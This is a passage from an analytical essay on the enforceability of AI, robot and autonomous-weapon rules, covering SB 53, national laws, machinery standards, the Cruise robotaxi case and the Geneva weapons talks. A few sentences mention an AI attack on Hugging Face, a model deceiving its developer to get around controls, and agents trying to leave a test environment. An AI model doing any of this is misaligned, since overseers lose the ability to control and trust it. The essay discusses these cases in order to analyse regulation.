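California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with frontier models more directly. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and is strictest for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report before they release a new frontier model. The law protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per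 violation.

SB 53 makes a developer's own framework legally binding, which is a clear advantage over the voluntary principles that Google could rewrite at will. But the developer still writes the framework and can revise it later, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. A cautious company that makes many commitments therefore takes on more legal risk than a careless one that makes few.

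Unlike most AI laws, SB 53 covers some of what happens before release. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. They must also report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody. The attack might still count as a case of a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

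New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require large developers to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee these companies. The corresponding measure in Illinois is SB 315.

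A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales and 0.005% for one with $20 billion, so a company could treat it as a minor business expense. Fines per violation can add up if a court counts many violations, but failing to publish one document is probably a single violation. Publicity and the risk that other claimants will use the violation as evidence may deter a large company more than the fine does.

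State rules on AI can be fragile. In 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law against discrimination by AI systems that help to decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. The legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026 and then replaced it. Meanwhile, a court order held back enforcement, so the law did little for rejected applicants.

### Washington's attempt to stop the states

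Federal law adds little. The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated images, and requires online platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Congress has not passed a general law on the safety of frontier models, and the accord that President Trump and technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary.

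Trump has instead tried to restrain the states. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list state laws it considers onerous. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding. The order also called for a draft federal law to override, or preempt, such laws, and it criticised Colorado's law by name.

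A president can't repeal a state statute by executive order, so California's law stays in force unless a court strikes it down or Congress preempts it. The order can still weaken a law before a judge rules on it, because a state may drop a rule rather than lose federal money or pay for a long lawsuit. There is a reasonable case for one national standard, since a developer cannot easily comply with 50 different definitions of a safety incident. But if Congress removed the state laws without passing its own, American frontier developers would have fewer binding duties than they do now.

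Several bills would create such duties. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that the bill would set up a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, or about $91 million for a violation that lasted a year. An older bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a federal evaluation programme before deploying them, with fines of at least $1 million a day.

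Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to introduce them again. The new Congress may be friendlier to them. Democrats won both chambers in November, and voter surveys suggest that worries about AI and data centres contributed, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. But Trump opposes regulation of the industry and can veto a bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require many Republican votes.

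### China and South Korea

China regulated generative AI before the EU's law was finished. Its Interim Measures, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer the public AI-generated text, images or other content. Services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Under a 2024 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, human testers put at least 1,000 questions to a model, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

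These are some of the most enforceable AI rules anywhere, since a regulator can keep a service off the market until it passes. Much of what they enforce is censorship. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power. They also impose more familiar duties on discrimination, privacy and intellectual property. Making AI rules enforceable therefore does not ensure that what they require is ethical.

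The measures have the same gap as the EU's law. They exempt companies and institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory could test a dangerous agent on its own computers without being subject to them, though general cybersecurity and criminal laws would still apply.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies must tell users when a service relies on generative AI and label its output. Companies that provide AI for high-impact purposes, such as medical care, hiring or loan decisions, must manage its risks and keep it under human supervision. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life. Large foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative.

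The penalties in South Korea's law are weak. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government announced that it would impose no fines for at least the first year. After that, a large developer that saves more than $20,000 by ignoring a duty would still profit if the ministry fined it every time. The government has argued that companies need time to adapt, which is sensible for a new law, but the maximum fine will still be low when the grace period ends.

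### A treaty with few duties

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, wrote the first binding international treaty on AI. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed this Framework Convention when it opened for signature in September 2024, but signing doesn't bind a signatory to the whole treaty. The convention enters into force about three months after five signatories ratify it, including at least three Council members, and had not done so by the end of 2025.

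Even in force, the convention would have limited effect. It requires states to ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to offer remedies to people harmed by AI. It binds governments directly but lets each state choose how to address private companies. It leaves out national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security. It provides for reports and meetings of the parties but no fines, and companies would face penalties only under national law.

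Research on systems that nobody can use yet is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption is better drafted than the AI Act's because it depends on what a test might do rather than on whether a product is on sale. A state that copied it into national law could regulate a dangerous test before the system being tested escaped.

The treaty's reach is also limited. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that eleven states outside the Council helped negotiate it, five in Latin America and the rest rich countries. None of the eleven was in Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or continental East Asia, so China had no part in it.

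### How much of the world's AI governance is binding

These are the best-known laws, and listing only them could misrepresent the rest of the world. Two recent surveys cover more countries. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) covers 135. Researchers in every region, working in local languages and legal systems, collected more than 68,000 data points for the period from November 2023 to September 2025. For each of 17 policy areas, they recorded whether a country had a framework, whether it was binding and whether anyone had put it into practice.

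The index records some form of commitment in 126 of the 135 countries, but the average score for how far these commitments reach in practice is about 35 out of 100. Active frameworks covering a policy area were binding in 58% of cases in the Global North and 22% in the Global South. The AI Act accounts for about two-thirds of the enforceable protections countries gained since the index's first edition. Only 39 countries protect workers, and 28 have an independent oversight body.

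Adams and colleagues found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases with an active framework, and in 45% of such cases in the Global South. A "case" is one policy area in one country, so these figures are not shares of countries. Governments may also do work that they never publish, so the true share could be higher. But evidence of some implementation can show only that an agency has started to act, not that anyone is safer.

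In a foreword to the index, Robert Opp of the United Nations Development Programme points to shortages of money, infrastructure and technical staff to explain the gap between North and South. Vilas Dhar, who heads a foundation that funds work on AI, puts more weight on bargaining power. Poorer countries depend on technology they can't replace, he argues, and Peru has written one of the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the South. If Dhar is right, training more regulators won't be enough, because a small country that threatens to ban a foreign model may harm itself more than the developer.

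The index is now somewhat out of date because its data end the day after California's governor signed SB 53, before South Korea's law took effect and before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on models. It also covers responsible AI in general, so a country can score well without any rule for frontier developers.

Schwab and colleagues address that second problem. They read the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty "AI middle powers", jurisdictions with economic or regulatory weight but no frontier developer of their own. The EU counts as one of the twenty. Their data, as of 30 July 2026, cover four subjects:

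- assessing systemic risks
- evaluating models and verifying the results
- prohibiting uses or capabilities and detecting breaches
- reporting serious incidents

They recorded each provision separately, along with each confirmed absence, and asked experts on the individual jurisdictions to check the findings.

Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions have provisions on at least three of these subjects, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. This figure is unrelated to the index's 22% for the Global South, which counts different things in different countries. Eleven jurisdictions have provisions on all four subjects, but only five have more than one on each. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires model developers to have their models evaluated. Many have set up bodies that can test models, but almost none of these bodies can act on the results.

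Another weakness of the prohibitions is that they target what a person does with an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. A ban on using AI to attack a hospital gives a regulator a reason to act once somebody attacks or tries to. The regulator could act earlier if the law banned releasing a model that can carry out such an attack unaided, though somebody would have to test the model first.

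This working paper leaves out the United States and China, where companies build most frontier models, so its finding about evaluation doesn't show whether those two countries require it. China tests public AI services for forbidden content. California's SB 53 makes large developers explain how they assess catastrophic risk but doesn't prescribe a particular test or require an outside tester.

### Four laws and the five parts of an enforceable rule

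All four laws in the table specify who must comply and which body can act on a breach. They differ more in how that body would discover a breach and what it could do in response.

| Part | EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | California's SB 53 | China's Interim Measures | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named duty-holder | The model's provider | Frontier developers, mainly those with over $500 million in revenue | Companies offering generative AI to the public | Companies that develop or provide AI |
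| Testable duty | Yes for documents and incident reports, less so for "reducing" risk | Yes for publishing and reporting, but the company writes its own safety framework | Yes for registration and pre-release tests, less so for vague content bans | Yes for labels, less so for managing risk |
| Way to detect breaches | Information requests, model evaluations, complaints and whistleblowers | Company reports and whistleblowers | Review before launch, inspections and complaints | Ministry investigations and complaints |
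| Body empowered to act | The Commission, through its AI Office | The attorney general | The internet regulator and other ministries | The science ministry |
| Sanction that matters | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, and removal from the market | Up to $1 million per violation | Suspension of the service and penalties under other laws | Up to about $20,000, after a grace period |

As written, the EU's rules come closest to having all five parts. China's measures have the strongest check before release, but it mainly targets content the state dislikes. South Korea's law doesn't meet the requirement in the last row, and California's barely meets it for the richest companies.

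A developer can do a great deal with a model before these rules apply. A company that automates its research might use its best model in-house for months, and the danger that worries Amodei would arise during that time. The AI Act may not cover this internal use, the Chinese measures don't, and California mainly requires summaries of the company's own assessments. A duty that started when training passed a certain size would close much of this gap, but it would also burden experiments that never leave the laboratory, which is why the EU excluded research.

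Laws are also hard to enforce when harm crosses borders. An agent running in a data centre in one country can break into a server in another within seconds, but a regulator's best sanctions usually apply only within its own borders. The EU can remove a model from its market, but that deters only companies that sell there. China can block a foreign service, but that won't stop an agent that attacks without offering any service. Regulators can also struggle to examine a model. The New Indian Express reports that the EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US government put export controls on it.

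A strict law in one large market sometimes improves conduct elsewhere, because a company may prefer to sell a single product worldwide. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether this will happen with AI. One side argues that people elsewhere gain little, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and write the extra documents only for European customers. The other side replies that the safety measures in the EU's AI code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, apply to the model itself. They add that separate versions for each market would cost too much. The second argument is more convincing for changes made during training than for filters or tests that a company can apply in only one region.

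Most of these laws also rely on what companies declare about themselves. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk, and applies its strictest duties, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but developers count those operations themselves. A developer that used 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations but reported 9 × 10²⁴ would avoid the presumption. When the duties for high-risk systems begin, companies will assess most of those systems themselves, without an outside inspector. The AI Office can demand documents and run evaluations, but it first needs a reason to suspect that a declaration is false.

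Incident reports have the same weakness, and the reporting duties leave out much of what a regulator would want to know. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of SB 53 with the AI Act by Gomez and colleagues, who found no duty to report near misses and no way to combine related incidents that are each too small to report. If a company's agents tried to leave their test environment 40 times and failed each time, the pattern would be a useful warning, but the company could keep it to itself until an attempt succeeded.

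## Which rules bind robots and autonomous weapons

Rules for robots are older and stricter than rules for AI models, because dangerous machinery is an old problem. Britain ordered mill owners to fence off dangerous machines in 1844, and most industrial countries now have safety laws that cover factory robots. These laws contain little about ethics. A manufacturer must stop its robot from crushing, burning or electrocuting anyone, but a robot that films its owners at home could still pass a safety inspection.

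### Europe's new machinery law

The EU is about to replace its 2006 Machinery Directive with a regulation. DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a guide from the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, explains that manufacturers must apply the directive through 19 January 2027 and only the regulation from 20 January. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, notes that the regulation applies directly in every member state and binds manufacturers and others in the supply chain, such as importers.

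A manufacturer has to list its machine's hazards, design out the ones it can, put guards around the rest and warn users about any remaining danger. It then declares that the machine complies and attaches the CE mark, which it needs to sell the machine in the EU. For most machines it does all of this itself, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six riskier categories that an outside body must assess, including lifts for servicing vehicles. Two of the six involve AI: safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that rely on machine learning, and machines with such a system built in.

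The outside check depends on whether the learning software performs a safety function. One warehouse robot might use machine learning to find the fastest route and rely on a conventional laser scanner to cut the motor when somebody comes near, so a mistake by the learned software would only delay parcels. Another might use a learned camera system to detect people in front of it. Only the second robot falls into the riskier category.

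The regulation also sets duties for self-evolving machines that resemble what safety researchers want for AI models, and these duties are more concrete than anything in the EU's rules on frontier models. The machines must not act outside their defined task and space, people must be able to correct them at all times, and they must store data about their safety decisions for a year so that the authorities can check those decisions.

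However, the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour". According to Cristal Standards (2025), a trade blog, it is unclear whether the term covers only software that keeps learning after the sale or also software that stopped learning after training. Most machine-learning products are of the second kind. If the term covers only the first kind, a manufacturer could train a person-detecting camera, freeze the software and avoid the compulsory outside check. There is some logic to exempting frozen software, since an inspector can test the same version that customers will use. But a frozen system can still fail to recognise someone in an unusual posture, and the manufacturer may not have tested for that.

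Updates are also hard to handle under a law built around the moment of sale. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, those who modify machinery will have to assess the risk. If a factory owner changes a robot's software in a way the manufacturer didn't plan, and the change creates a danger that requires new protection, the owner takes on the manufacturer's duties. Updates the manufacturer planned don't count as such a modification, so the original risk assessment has to cover them. This works for a robot arm that gets one predictable update a year, but less well for a household robot whose manufacturer replaces the underlying AI model every few months and can't predict what the next one will do.

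The regulation lets each member state set its own fines, so the same breach may cost more in one country than in another. National authorities can also order an unsafe machine off the market, which is a serious penalty for a company with a large unsold stock.

### How hard a robot may hit

The regulation sets goals, and technical standards describe how to meet them. The best-known standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, from the International Organization for Standardization. One part applies to the robot's manufacturer and the other to the company that installs it in a factory. ISO revised both parts in 2025 and added material from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, on robots that work beside people without a fence.

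The 2016 specification shows how precise a robot rule can be. It sets limits on the force with which a robot may hit each part of the body, and converts them into a speed by treating the collision as a weight hitting a spring. The highest permitted speed is

*v* = *F* / √(*µk*)

where *F* is the force limit, *k* is the stiffness of the body part and *µ* combines the moving mass of the robot with that of the body part. For a brief blow to the chest, *F* is 280 newtons, *k* is 25,000 newtons per metre and the chest counts as 40 kilograms. If the robot's moving mass is 20 kilograms, *µ* is 1 / (1/40 + 1/20), or about 13.3 kilograms. The robot may then move at about 0.49 metres per second, which is slower than a walk. An inspector can check that with a force gauge, whereas no instrument can measure whether an AI system is "fair".

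ISO standards are voluntary, but they often have legal consequences. If the European Commission lists a standard under the machinery law, the authorities presume that a machine built to that standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers, so most manufacturers follow it. The United States has no federal workplace rule specifically for robots. Inspectors there rely on every employer's general duty to remove recognised serious hazards, and an industry standard is good evidence that the industry recognised a hazard.

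A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers personal-care robots. The 2014 edition deals with robots that fetch and carry, wearable devices that help people move, and machines that transport people. It addresses collisions, falls and similar hazards.

Humanoid robots don't fit these standards well. The usual emergency stop for a robot arm cuts the power, and the arm stays where it is. A two-legged robot has to keep adjusting its balance, so cutting the power may make a 60-kilogram machine fall on the person who pressed the button. In 2025 ISO began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Meanwhile, the simplest precaution is to keep people away. Agility Robotics, an American manufacturer, has run its humanoid Digit in cordoned-off areas of warehouses, but this gives up much of the advantage of a robot shaped to work where people do.

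China, which has more than 100 manufacturers of humanoid robots, published a national framework of standards for these robots in early 2026. Its six parts cover areas ranging from computing and limbs to applications, safety and ethics. Such a framework mainly lists the standards the country needs, and experts still have to write many of them. Chinese national standards can be mandatory or recommended, so an ethics standard would bind manufacturers only if the state made it mandatory or another rule required them to follow it.

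### What a safe robot can still do

In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that test versions of a robot vacuum cleaner had taken pictures that ended up on social media, including one of a woman on the toilet. The testers had agreed to share data with the manufacturer, which sent images to a contractor whose workers labelled them. Passing every collision test would not have prevented the leak. In Europe, data-protection law covers such cases, but its inspectors are not the ones who enforce machinery law.

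Emotional manipulation is harder to regulate. A companion robot could tell a lonely owner that it will miss her if she cancels her subscription. The British principles of 2010 opposed this use of pretended feelings, but BS 8611, the standard that took them up, is voluntary. The EU AI Act bans manipulation only if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, and a few unwanted subscription payments may not qualify. The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to limit the psychological stress of working with a machine, but a robot that exploits its owner's affection may not cause her any stress.

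### The Cruise robotaxi

The Machinery Regulation excludes cars, which have their own safety laws. California provides one of the clearest examples of rules being enforced against an AI-driven machine. A company there needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to run cars without drivers, and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers. In August 2023 the commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco around the clock. The city's fire chief had objected that robotaxis were getting in the way of her crews.

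On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it was designed to do after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, according to a law firm Cruise hired to investigate. Cruise's staff planned to play the whole video rather than describe the dragging. In some meetings a poor internet connection interrupted the video, and nobody mentioned the dragging. The DMV said it saw only footage up to the first stop and learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise's written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration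 (NHTSA) also left out the dragging.

Four authorities then used different powers:

| Authority | Power | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| California DMV | Suspend a permit immediately if the cars are dangerous or the company misrepresents their safety | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, for both reasons |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Control passenger service and penalise companies that mislead it | Suspended the service and settled for $112,500 |
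| NHTSA | Demand crash reports and order recalls | Imposed a $1.5 million penalty, after Cruise had recalled 950 cars |
| US Justice Department | Prosecute anyone who falsifies a report to influence a federal investigation | Settled for a $500,000 criminal fine, after Cruise admitted filing a false report |

The suspension had a far greater effect on Cruise than the fines. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, while General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on the company. If fines had been the only risk, staying silent might have been a reasonable one to take. Without its permits, Cruise couldn't run driverless cars in San Francisco, its main market. Two days after the suspension, it voluntarily stopped driverless service in other states, and its chief executive resigned in November. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition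 and the cost of expansion.

All five parts of an enforceable rule were present. California knew which company to hold responsible, the duty to report a crash was easy to test, and several bodies could impose serious sanctions. Detection was the weakest part, since the DMV learned about the dragging only because another agency had seen the footage. The permits didn't prevent the crash, but they made it possible to take the cars off the road within about three weeks. That is a good result when a car injures one person, but it would be much too late for a system that could do irreversible damage in a day.

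The case is also evidence that strict permit requirements don't destroy an industry. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, needed the same permits as Cruise and kept expanding while Cruise collapsed.

### Robotaxi rules today

California still requires both permits. Police there used to have nobody to ticket when a driverless car broke a traffic rule. Since July 2026, a state law has let officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the DMV. The law doesn't set a fine for such a notice, but repeated notices could help the DMV justify restricting a permit. Texas let companies operate for years without a special permit, then passed a law in 2025 that requires state authorisation for commercial driverless vehicles.

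At the federal level, manufacturers certify for themselves that their cars meet safety standards, and NHTSA steps in when it finds a defect. In December 2025, for example, Waymo recalled its software after its cars drove past stopped school buses. NHTSA still requires companies to report crashes, but in 2025 it gave them more time to do so and exempted some minor crashes. Britain has gone further in assigning responsibility. Under its Automated Vehicles Act 2024, an authorised company, rather than the person in the seat, will be responsible for how a car drives itself. The government plans to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

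Frontier AI developers in the United States do not need a comparable permit, so regulators had no permit to suspend after the attack on Hugging Face.

### What the law of war already requires

The Machinery Regulation excludes weapons as well. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Not all autonomous weapons use AI, and many military drones aren't autonomous because a pilot controls them remotely.

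International humanitarian law, also known as the law of war, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to rifles. A News, a Turkish broadcaster, lists its three main duties. If a commander wants to destroy a tank parked beside a clinic, they mean roughly this:

- **Distinction:** the commander may aim at the tank and its crew, but not at the clinic or its patients.
- **Proportionality:** the commander must call off the attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.
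- **Precaution:** the commander must take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as waiting until the clinic closes.

Many states must also review new weapons before using them, under Article 36 of a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel never joined that treaty, though the United States carries out reviews under its own policy. An internal Pentagon directive, updated in 2023, also requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can rewrite the directive.

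Critics think these duties are not enough because they rely on someone to weigh the circumstances of each attack. As A News explains, the operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

A hypothetical drone recognises 95% of enemy fighters and mistakes 5% of civilians for fighters. On a battlefield with 900 fighters and 100 civilians, it would pick out 855 fighters and 5 civilians. In a town with 100 fighters among 10,000 people, the same drone would pick out 95 fighters and 495 civilians, so more than four-fifths of its targets would be civilians. A laboratory review could approve the drone for the battlefield, but whether it is lawful elsewhere depends on who is nearby when it attacks. A commander who releases it for several hours can't be sure who that will be.

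Autonomous weapons can also make it harder to hold an individual responsible for shooting a civilian. A soldier who does so deliberately commits a war crime. If a drone shoots a civilian because of a software error, the commander didn't intend it, and the programmer may have been careless at most. The state still owes reparations, but a court may find no individual to convict. Defenders of existing law answer that the same is true of a missile with a faulty guidance system. That argument is reasonable for rare malfunctions, but less persuasive when a commander knows that a weapon regularly makes mistakes and nobody can predict which civilians it will hit.

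### A definition, but a thinner text

States have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and incendiary bombs through separate protocols. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in 2023 the treaty's members told a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was already good enough to start negotiations.

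The experts agreed on a report in September 2026. Aurel Sari, in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), calls it a significant diplomatic breakthrough because the experts reached consensus on a set of elements for an instrument, but he considers its description of an autonomous weapon only a mixed success. The description covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without an operator's intervention.

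Sari thinks this wording leaves important questions open. Earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated, which would have left out a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. The new text requires only that the components operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a computer may confirm it and whichever launcher is closest may fire, so nobody can say in advance which equipment makes up the weapon. States might then have to review sensors that aren't weapons at all. The wording also looks too narrow because, read literally, it leaves out a system designed to maim people without killing them.

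The report affirms that human control and judgement are necessary to comply with the law. But according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others weakened it. The final version dropped references to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, and to whether a weapon is predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. It also covers only humanitarian law, whereas an earlier draft covered all international law. Humanitarian law applies in armed conflict, so the text would not cover police using an armed robot against demonstrators, although human-rights law would still apply.

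Losing the wording on design matters most for enforcement. Inspectors can examine how a state develops and tests a weapon before it kills anyone. If the rules cover only the weapon's use, the evidence has to come from the battlefield, where the attacking army controls most of it.

### Geneva, November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference of the convention met in Geneva from 16 November and finished in the early hours of the 21st. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on one. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A month earlier, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations on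 an instrument in a committee of the UN General Assembly.

None of this was enough, because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, which lets any of them block a proposal. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and Israel did most of the blocking, mainly because they didn't want a binding instrument. Some delegations also objected to the word "negotiate". The conference replaced it with "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

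Under the compromise, the experts will work on an instrument during 2027 and 2028 and then recommend what legal form it should take. They could propose a binding protocol, but every party would again have to agree to it. A dispute over procedure also prevented the conference from reviewing how states comply with the convention's existing protocols, which was supposed to be one of its main purposes.

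Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", but conceded in AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* that people could take a pessimistic view of it. A News reported her saying that the path to a binding instrument was "still open". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, regretted that states had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules (ICRC, 2026). Max Tegmark, the founder of the Future of Life Institute, complained that states were content to keep talking "while these weapons enable atrocities".

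Nakamitsu is right that the change is real, since states had never before told the experts to develop an international instrument itself. But a state that wants no binding rule gave up very little, because it can take part for two years and still say no in 2028. Supporters could move the talks to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. That would probably produce a treaty sooner, but Russia and the United States wouldn't have to join it.

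### For and against a ban

The Red Cross wants to outlaw autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can predict, and to restrict the rest. Its legal director, Cordula Droege, says in Qubit's *A Vöröskereszt szerint mielőbb szabályozni kell az autonóm fegyverek használatát* (2026) that the aim is to draw red lines, not to prohibit every autonomous weapon. A ship's automatic gun that shoots down incoming missiles could therefore remain legal.

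The moral argument for these limits is that a machine shouldn't decide to kill a human being, however accurate it is. Droege calls the targeting of people by machines a moral boundary. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths won't accept this argument, and would ask whether the machine kills fewer civilians than a frightened young soldier. The UN human rights office made a second argument before the conference, warning that without a prohibition, autonomous weapons that target people could increasingly reach armed groups and criminals. A treaty wouldn't bind criminals, but it could reduce the number of factories that make such weapons and the stocks available to steal.

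Opponents say existing law is adequate, and that autonomy may make attacks more accurate. They also have a strong military argument, which is that a country fighting for survival would lose a valuable weapon by renouncing semi-autonomous drones, and couldn't be sure that the other side had done the same. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Qubit describes semi-autonomous drones there whose AI takes over for the final approach, so they can hit a target after losing the link.

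Both camps can overstate what a treaty would cover. Israel's army used AI to draw up lists of targets in Gaza, according to Qubit. Such software isn't an autonomous weapon under the usual definition if a person approves each strike, even after spending only a few seconds on each name. A ban on autonomous weapons might therefore not cover that practice.

Supporters of early action often point to blinding lasers. In 1995 a review conference of the same convention adopted a protocol that prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness. At the time, a Chinese company was offering such a laser for export in a portable version, and the US Army was developing one that soldiers could mount on a rifle. The United States dropped its opposition, and the US Army cancelled its weapon. The protocol entered into force in 1998, and no army is known to have used blinding lasers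 on a large scale since.

The protocol banning blinding laser weapons is a success for a rule made before the harm was common, and it came from a body that works by consensus. It has no inspectors or penalties, so it lacks two parts of an enforceable rule. States seem to have complied anyway, perhaps because they gave up so little. They can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these accidentally blind someone, and their soldiers have many other weapons for stopping an enemy.

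Autonomous weapons are much more useful than blinding lasers, and several armies may already have them. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, mentions concerns about weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Autonomous weapons are also harder to recognise. A blinding laser needs special hardware, whereas a software update can make a remotely piloted drone autonomous without changing its appearance.

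The laser precedent therefore supports a narrow prohibition better than a general one. Like the 1995 protocol, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would single out one use that many people find abhorrent. Armies could still use autonomy against missiles and tanks. But infantry is a major target for the drones now in use, so losing the option to target people autonomously would matter much more to an army than losing a laser it had never fielded.

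## Whether companies keep voluntary promises when they compete

Armies lost little by giving up blinding lasers, but keeping a promise about AI can be expensive for a company. If it holds a model back for another month of safety tests, customers may switch to a rival, and an engineer who asks for the extra month may annoy a manager with a deadline.

### Developers and their code of ethics

Mittelstadt's doubts about codes of ethics rest partly on an experiment by McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), reported in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The researchers asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a fictional company as lead developer. They told about half of the participants only that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. They told the others that it was based on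 the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

Everyone then faced 11 dilemmas, most adapted from questions programmers had posted online. In one, the developer could copy company data to a personal hard drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. Of the 29 students who had seen the code, 27 chose to stay late, as did 32 of the 34 who hadn't. Seeing the code made no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 dilemmas, among either students or professionals.

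Nearly everyone gave the same answer to the hard-drive question without the code, so that question could show little about the code's effect. Other dilemmas divided people more evenly, but with only 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, a standard calculation suggests that the researchers could reliably detect only a shift of about 27 percentage points or more. They would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed the mind of one developer in ten. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, so the experiment compared a written code with a general appeal to ethics. It also recorded what people said they would do, which may be better than what they do at work.

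*Codes of ethics in IT* (Kluge Corrêa, William Santos and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar randomised trial with 225 IT students and professionals, which presented the ACM's code in multimedia form and again found no measurable effect. Two null results make a large effect unlikely, at least when people only read or watch a code. Requiring developers to apply an ethical method may work better. Vakkuri and Kemell (2019) found in *Implementing AI Ethics in Practice* that developers who used a step-by-step method from business ethics showed more responsibility, even though they weren't using it out of personal conviction.

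McNamara and colleagues also happened to find that knowing about a real scandal did seem to affect students' decisions. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen case, in which software cut a car's pollution only when it detected an emissions test. None of the 19 students who recognised the story said they would build such software, but some of the others said they would. Volkswagen had paid about $30 billion by then, and knowing what happened to a company that cheated may be more persuasive than a list of principles. However, students who follow the news may simply be more careful.

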